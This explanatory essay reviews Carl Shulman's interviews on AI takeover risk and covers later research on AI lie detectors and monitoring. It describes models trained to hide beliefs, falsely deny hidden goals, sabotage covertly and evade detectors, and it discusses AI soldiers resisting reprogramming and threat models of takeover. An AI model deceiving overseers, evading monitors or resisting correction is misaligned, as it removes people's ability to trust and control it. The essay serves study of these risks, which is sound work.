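An AI might be safe enough to use even if it doesn't share human goals. Shulman described one that wants a somewhat different future than people do but has a strong aversion to lying. Such an aversion is easier to train than good judgement about the future of society, because people can check whether an AI lied more easily than whether its actions made the world better. Many takeover plans require deception early on, before the AI can retrain itself, so an AI with this aversion would refuse to carry them out. That could let people get more alignment work out of it before it became able to take over.

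Patel suggested that people are partially aligned in this way, since someone who dislikes his boss doesn't kill him. Shulman thought moral inhibitions were only part of the reason. People are also roughly equal in strength, and any individual is vastly outnumbered by everyone else. A criminal can't use the proceeds of a crime to make a million copies of himself and staff an army. AIs could, so their inhibitions would have to provide much of the restraint that other people's power provides in human society.

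Shulman conceded that there was an element of "plugging loopholes or playing whack-a-mole". An AI with an aversion to lying could still break into a server if it could do so without lying to anyone. So partial alignment is best seen as a way to gain time for the second route.

### Lie detectors since 2023

The early progress Shulman mentioned was a method that Collin Burns and colleagues released in 2022. It searched a network's internal activity for patterns that distinguish true statements from false ones, without needing labelled statements. But a method that finds truth does not necessarily find lies. *AgentDecept* (2026) points out that deception also depends on what an AI observed and the context in which it spoke. It also repeats critics' warning that the score from a probe, a small classifier trained on a network's internal activity, does not give direct access to a model's beliefs.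 *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) raises a deeper doubt about whether networks have any consistent mechanism that becomes active whenever they lie.

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tried to establish what their models believed before testing any detectors. They trained 13 versions of two Qwen models to hide something. One was trained to believe that the user was a woman. It used feminine forms when it translated the user's sentences into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. Its written reasoning showed that it held the belief. This check matters because the researchers found little evidence that most earlier models of this kind believed the opposite of what they said, so those models may not have been lying.

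Detectors that had worked on simpler lies did badly on these models. When a prompt told a model to lie, the three detectors that did not read its reasoning had median scores between 0.81 and 0.85, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. Across 31 models of very different sizes, they tended to do better on the more capable ones. On lies that came from training, their scores fell to between 0.50 and 0.65. An AI judge that read the models' reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had chosen models whose beliefs were visible there. Cooney and colleagues conclude that lie detectors cannot yet support confident claims about what a model believes, though they may be useful alongside other tools.

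Four months later, researchers at the safety organisation FAR.AI got much better results. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 152,980 conversations, about half of which contained a statement that contradicted something the AI had been told or could be assumed to know. They then tested the probes on agents that had an ordinary task and a secret one. After each action, they inserted a question, such as whether the agent had done anything the user did not ask for, and compared the probe's readings for "yes" and "no". As in the blue banana test, the researchers could check the detector against something they knew, because they had assigned the secret task themselves.

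On one set of these tasks, the best probe had a 98.7 per cent chance of scoring a randomly chosen act of sabotage above an innocent act. The best monitor that read only the agent's actions managed 97.7 per cent and cost far more to run. The researchers used the same measure to test whether probes could tell when a model was falsely denying a hidden goal. They tested eight models, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues. The probes scored between 90.4 and 99.7 per cent on five models, 81 and 83 per cent on two others, and 63 per cent on the last. Measuring how far each model leaned towards admitting the lie worked about as well on average, so much of the probes' success may come from models being close to confessing.

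The most worrying result came from a model that Hollinsworth and colleagues trained themselves. It steered business customers towards a fictional company called Bird Labs and denied doing so, but behaved normally with free-tier customers. The probe caught 94 per cent of its false denials to business customers but only 2 per cent of those to free-tier customers. The researchers suggest that the version of the model that free-tier customers use in some sense believes it has no hidden goal.

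This weakens the first step of Shulman's argument, because the knowledge may be in the network but inactive when someone asks about it. An AI that turned hostile only when it saw a real opportunity could then pass a lie-detector test at any other time. One possible remedy is to include an example of the hidden behaviour in the conversation, which raised the probe's score on one model from 63 to 93 per cent. Lie detection would therefore have to be combined with Shulman's other idea, making the AI believe that its opportunity had come.

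Researchers have made some progress on that as well. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes work by Anthropic on Claude's awareness of being tested, in which simple activation steering did better than more complicated methods. Steering changes a model's internal activity while it runs, much as Shulman's induced hallucination would. In January 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* reported that the company had made its automated audits more realistic so that models would be less likely to recognise them, and that its audits before release could catch a model trained to sabotage the company overtly. The AIs Shulman described would hide their intentions, so they would be harder to catch.

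There is also some evidence that models represent their own misbehaviour internally. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports that a clear internal signal accompanies reward hacking and that probes can detect it in real time. This is encouraging, but cheating on a current task is easier to detect than a plan to misbehave later.

Neither Cooney and colleagues nor Hollinsworth and colleagues ran the experiment Shulman most wanted, which was to train models to beat the detectors. Two of the FAR.AI researchers, Chris Cundy and Adam Gleave, had reported in 2025 that training a model with a lie detector can teach it either to be honest or to evade the detector.

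Meanwhile, companies have become less ambitious about fully explaining their models and more interested in tools they can use soon. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, partly because models' written reasoning may become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The same change weakens the detector that did best in Cooney and colleagues' tests.

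Anthropic has trained Claude to translate its internal activity into readable text, which comes close to the mind-reading Shulman hoped for. As written reasoning becomes less informative, Lindsey considers it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy tools that inspect a model's internal activity directly. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood and that some of the most useful could get worse as AI develops.

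Shulman was right that people could build working lie detectors and improve them by experiment, but the evidence does not yet support relying on them against an AI that is trying to beat them, as the second route requires.

### Evidence that governments could act on

Lie detectors could also help by changing what governments believe. Shulman said it was clearly worth spending a year or more on an intelligence explosion, instead of a few months, if that could avert a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe. Governments might still fail to agree to this because they doubted the danger or one another's sincerity. He compared this to climate change, where decades of evidence eventually persuaded most people and led to some action, though less than he thought best.

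His example was a discovery that "GPT-6 is planning to takeover the world if it ever gets the chance". With proof like that, each government would have more reason to slow down and would expect its rivals to want the same, since they could see the same danger. Patel added that wars often start because one side thinks the other is bluffing. But Shulman thought that once safety work had brought the apparent risk down to 1 per cent or 0.1 per cent, people might round it to zero and go ahead.

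GPT-6 now exists, and nothing OpenAI has published about it is such a proof. Even so, in July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. In November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next, a far shorter delay than Shulman had in mind. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. Shulman hoped that clear evidence of hostile motives in AI systems would overcome this kind of suspicion.

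## The long-run future, and how listeners and other forecasters responded

A world that avoids a forcible takeover could still end up with far more AIs than people. Carl Shulman told Patel that AIs should receive moral consideration over time. He hoped for a joint society of humans and AIs rather than a civilisation that treated almost its entire population as property.

### Who protects people in a joint society

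Patel doubted that people would matter much in such a society, since purpose-built machines would outperform anything descended from biology. Shulman answered that personal strength matters little even now. Most people could not survive a fight to the death, let alone hold off an army, but legal institutions protect them. In the future, each person could have an aligned AI that acts as a lawyer, spots scams far more sophisticated than today's, and works out which votes would serve their interests.

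This reminded Patel of endangered species. People pay for the animals' habitats and prosecute those who kill them, but he was not sure he wanted humanity to become the endangered species of the galaxy. Shulman thought the motives were different. Conservationists don't try to give wild animals what they want, such as mates, or food when they are hungry. He preferred to compare the AI to a legal guardian, who normally serves the ward's interests but sometimes abuses the position. Solving alignment would make abuse less likely.

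Patel then wondered whether the assistant's job would be like explaining a negotiation to a chimpanzee. Shulman pointed out that a president has the final say over science policy without understanding most of the sciences. An assistant could describe a proposed society's population density or average life satisfaction. It could explain that one piece of government software uses more energy than another but makes data loss less likely, and ask which the person prefers. Shulman thought people could understand almost everything they care about in this way.

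This is a good answer to the chimpanzee comparison, but someone still has to enforce the arrangement. Shulman admitted that governing a large AI population that could take over as soon as it coordinated would be a new kind of problem. Democracy works partly because the side with most of the population usually also has most of the soldiers and police, who are reluctant to shoot protesters they agree with. Robot forces would remove that protection, because whoever set their motives could choose their loyalties. Shulman mentioned, as an early sign of how easy this might be, that someone had reversed a GPT model's political leanings with a little extra training on conservative data.

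He returned to the problem in 2024, in a two-part interview with 80,000 Hours. He told Wiblin that AI soldiers should refuse illegal orders, as human soldiers must, and should also resist illegal reprogramming so that a plotter couldn't remove the refusal. Political rivals would audit the AIs' motives together and, he hoped, approve them by a large supermajority. Shulman also suggested holding elections more often if technological change became ten or a hundred times faster, though Wiblin thought this would require a constitutional amendment in the United States.

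Under the proposal, an AI that resists illegal reprogramming must judge which changes are illegal, and it will resist a legitimate correction if it wrongly judges that correction illegal.

### Lock-in and compressed time

Much of the change in human societies comes from new technology, and Patel asked what would happen when there was nothing left to discover. Shulman expected the acceleration to end quickly. If one doubling took four months, the next two months, then one month, then two weeks, and so on, infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months, so physical limits must stop the pattern before then. Slower growth must also end, because an economy that grew by 2 per cent a year for 10,000 years would become about 10^86 times larger, while the observable universe contains only around 10^80 atoms. Fashion could keep changing for much longer, because people abandon a style once it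 becomes popular.

Shulman's larger worry was lock-in, a state that a society can never leave once it enters. Examples are extinction and a dictatorship that programs AI police to keep a copy of the dictator's mind in power forever. He imagined a democracy in which each election cycle has a one in 50 chance of producing such a regime. The democracy's chance of lasting *n* cycles is 0.98^*n*. With elections every four years, that chance falls to a half after about 137 years and to 0.6 per cent after 1,000. For an even chance of lasting a billion years, the risk at each election would have to be about one in 360 million.

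A society that faces a constant risk of destruction, however small, will eventually be destroyed. To last indefinitely, it must keep reducing the risk fast enough or rule out the fatal outcomes altogether. But ruling them out is a form of lock-in. A constitution that no later majority can change would stop a future dictator but also prevent people from correcting its mistakes. Shulman expected plenty of diversity within such limits, because a future that human institutions approved step by step would probably reflect people's different tastes. He considered his ideas about what people might do with distant galaxies highly speculative.

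Fast-thinking AIs could bring these dangers much closer. If a civilisation-ending war happens once in every 1,000 years of experienced time, minds running 1,000 times faster than ours would face one every calendar year, and minds running a million times faster would face one about every nine hours. This assumes that danger grows with the speed of thought, which is only partly true, since building factories and moving armies takes time however fast anyone thinks. Political crises and cyberattacks could speed up much more. Shulman also saw an advantage in the shorter timescale. People neglect a war that might come in 50 years but would work hard to prevent one that might come this year, so they might agree to permanent bans on the worst weapons.

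People might also use AI to lock in their own beliefs. Shulman told Wiblin that few people would buy a service that openly offered to lie to them, but someone certain of a religion or political cause might ask an AI companion to help protect that commitment. The companion could then shape everything the person read and heard. AI would also make it cheap to produce convincing propaganda for views that now have almost no expert supporters.

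A government might do this to its own leaders. The Soviet Union fell after Mikhail Gorbachev, who thought it was terrible in many ways, rose to the top and refused to hold it together by force. A ruling party that used AI to maximise its officials' loyalty scores might never promote someone like Gorbachev, and its future leaders might come to believe their own propaganda. Shulman suggested warning such regimes about this effect and denying them access to powerful models, but freely downloadable models would make it hard to deny access. His best guess was still that AI would do far more to spread the truth than to suppress it.

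### Crowding and war between the stars

Patel asked whether population must eventually grow until most people have barely enough to live on, as Thomas Malthus feared. Shulman argued that falling human birth rates would not prevent this, because AIs can copy themselves very quickly and soon earn back the cost. Suppose a tax on natural resources pays every mind an equal income. Those who want copies will keep making them until the income barely pays for one more mind. If the tax raises *F* and a mind costs *c* to run, the population grows to about *F/c* and everyone's income falls to *c*, even for people who never made a copy.

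A law could require anyone who creates a mind to give it a minimum amount of wealth. Alternatively, some jurisdictions could divide their resources among many minds while others supported fewer, richer ones. Shulman expected people to disagree about any rule that prevented the creation of minds with far better lives than people have now. He did not predict how societies would settle that disagreement. Equal voting rights would raise a similar problem in his joint society, because a faction could copy itself into a majority.

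He also said he did not know whether attackers or defenders would have the advantage in interstellar war. Distance favours defenders. Sending anything at close to the speed of light takes enormous energy, and a grain of dust can destroy it on the way. But stars release their energy slowly, so even a very inefficient conquest could be worthwhile. An attacker that used 1,000 years of a star's output to capture another star could hold it for a billion years. Defenders might deter this by turning their stars into black holes and using most of the energy before the attacker arrived.

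### What listeners made of it

Patel called the second episode the one "that had the biggest impact on my worldview". He told Shulman that he knew of perhaps three people who took such a rigorous approach to the whole picture. Most of the written response came from the discussion sites LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, where many readers already took AI risk seriously, so it is a poor guide to how economists, security officials or most AI researchers would judge the argument.

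Forum readers particularly liked the account of the intelligence explosion. One found it fresh but wanted to know how anyone could tell when the explosion had begun. The LessWrong post *Request* agreed with the many people who had recommended the interview, but called it unfair to expect anyone to sit through seven hours. It asked for an organised written version, ideally one Shulman would publish in a journal.

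Another reader was disappointed that Shulman, though hopeful, had no new solution to alignment. The reader thought the plan was still to use weaker AIs to align stronger ones while trying to outpace the people making AI more capable. Shulman replied that he had chosen to focus on other topics and planned to say more about alignment and joint societies in later interviews.

Wei Dai, a cryptography engineer who writes about philosophy and AI safety, made the most searching criticism, objecting to leaving a powerful civilisation under the control of beings as weak and fragile as humans. People become addicted, believe absurd conspiracy theories and avoid obvious truths that would lower their status. AIs that developers reward for pleasing human evaluators may also learn to exploit these weaknesses. In Dai's view, lie detectors and adversarial training mostly replace obvious disasters with less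 obvious ones, in which people lose their judgement or never arrive at the right values.

Shulman answered that aligned AI could strengthen the processes by which science and prediction markets imperfectly correct their own errors. AIs could check arguments for consistency, cross-examine one another and test their forecasts far more cheaply than people can, on every kind of question, including philosophy. If these methods worked well enough to supervise AIs, he expected them to bring people's beliefs much closer together.

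Dai was not persuaded. He said that new ideas in philosophy and AI safety often fail, and that he had not seen this one in enough detail to judge it. He also thought people understood scientific progress far better than philosophical progress, so he found it suspicious that the same methods should work equally well for both. He would discount much of Shulman's optimism until Shulman produced a detailed account.

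LessWrong users later debated the same question. The philosopher Timothy Williamson holds that philosophy differs from the sciences no more than the sciences differ from one another. If he is right, AIs that become good at science have a better chance of becoming good at philosophy too. Dai replied that mathematics and natural science have at least partial formal accounts of good reasoning, while philosophy has nothing comparable. Another participant compared philosophy to chess, where confirming that a move is the best one can be as hard as finding it. If philosophy is like that, it is a problem for Shulman, whose alignment plan relies on people being able to check work they could not have done themselves.

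Dai described an AI that is otherwise aligned but has to decide quickly which alliances to join, how to bargain with rivals and how to modify itself. Its user may have no sensible view on these questions, and the AI may be unable to predict what the user would think after long reflection. Users could still choose badly after Shulman's assistants honestly explained the options. This objection to the joint society is stronger than Patel's because it applies even if the assistants do exactly what Shulman wants.

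### A fuller answer in 2024

Wiblin (2023) asked for interview questions in *I'm interviewing Carl Shulman*, and Dai was among those who replied. In the interview that followed, Shulman explained in more detail how AI might improve people's judgement. His main idea was to start with questions whose answers people can check. For example, a newspaper article can mislead readers using only true statements. An AI could test whether the article leaves readers with false beliefs about something on record, such as wheat production in Iowa, and then use what it learned to judge less clear-cut cases.

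Shulman told Wiblin that political opponents could win trust by each training a model to predict events accurately, then using interpretability to find out which claims it represents as true. If the models agreed, people who could not follow the technical work would have a reason to believe the answer, much as they have a reason to believe what scientists of different religions agree on about dinosaurs. The models might still share mistakes if they learned from the same data, and interpretability tools are still unreliable.

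Shulman used the COVID-19 pandemic to show how valuable trusted AI advice could be. The pandemic caused more than $10 trillion in damage, so he thought spending $100 billion a year to prevent another would be worthwhile. An AI adviser could have warned leaders about the political cost of waiting, and local officials could have pointed to its advice when they reported bad news. Wiblin objected that many people ignore good evidence, and that a party might want its opponents' policy to fail. Shulman thought leaders would at least listen to advisers their own allies had checked. If even 5 per cent of voters changed sides because of such advice, the political effect could be enormous.

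Forecasting is harder to train than this may suggest, because there is only one history to learn from. If developers train a model on whether there was a recession in 2008, they also reveal information about unemployment and health in the same period. Predictions about a million individual workers would provide much more independent evidence, but they would not test so directly how well a model predicts wars or elections.

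For philosophy, Shulman pointed to constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training models to follow rules written in ordinary language. If people can describe a good way of reasoning, an AI can check whether an argument follows it. This only partly answers Dai, who complains that people mostly can't say what good philosophical reasoning is. The question was still open when Forethought later interviewed him on its podcast. The topics included whether leading AIs' philosophical and strategic competence would lag dangerously behind their skill in coding, mathematics and science, and whether good institutions could make up for a lack of agreement in philosophy.

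### Forecasters, experts and markets

Shulman told Patel that his views were contrarian and that almost nobody used models as detailed as his. He said forecasters on the site Metaculus expected human-level AI to arrive "shockingly soon". Forecasters there put the chance of an AI disaster at a few per cent or less.

By Shulman's account, AI researchers in recent surveys expected human-level AI several decades later than the Metaculus forecasters did. Close to half of the researchers gave around a 10 per cent chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction, and the median estimate was 5 per cent. A small majority accepted the general argument for an intelligence explosion. Shulman noted that rewording the questions could produce very different answers, which suggested that most respondents had not thought hard about them.

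These figures are not directly comparable with Shulman's. A forcible takeover could leave many people alive, so someone could consistently consider it more likely than extinction. The difference in definitions could explain part of the gap, but Shulman said that he saw more risk than the typical expert did.

Patel also mentioned economists, who often expect bottlenecks to prevent explosive growth. Shulman replied that standard growth models commonly predict such growth when they include AI, but that even economists who studied AI had mostly not used realistic figures from the field. Tom Davidson had written a report for Open Philanthropy partly to fill that gap. The models' predictions still depend on how easily AI can replace human work, which is much of what the economists dispute.

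Patel also objected that investors who expected either explosive growth or the end of the world would borrow more and save less, pushing up interest rates. Shulman agreed that rates should eventually rise, mainly because people who could double their money quickly would not lend it at low rates. But he expected investors to bid up AI companies and chip makers first. In the 2010s he had helped identify firms that stood to benefit from AI, and as a group they had beaten the market. Even so, their prices were far below what they would be if investors expected AI to transform the world economy within ten years. He accepted that his view conflicted with the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that prices already reflect what investors can know.

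The first part of his forecast has held up well. Nvidia, one of the chip designers he named, first closed above $1 trillion in market value in June 2023, the month Patel released the interview, and passed $5 trillion in October 2025. That is only a few per cent of the value of the world's shares. Shulman thought AI companies together should be worth a large fraction of the global portfolio if his scenario was right. Investors may also be paying such prices for reasons other than belief in his scenario, either because they expect AI to be an ordinary but very profitable technology or because they are caught up in a bubble.

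Interest rates are harder to interpret because inflation, central banks and government borrowing also affect them, so a modest rise could have many explanations. A very large rise in inflation-adjusted rates, as companies competed to borrow for AI projects with exceptional returns, would be much stronger evidence that investors had come to expect what Shulman described.
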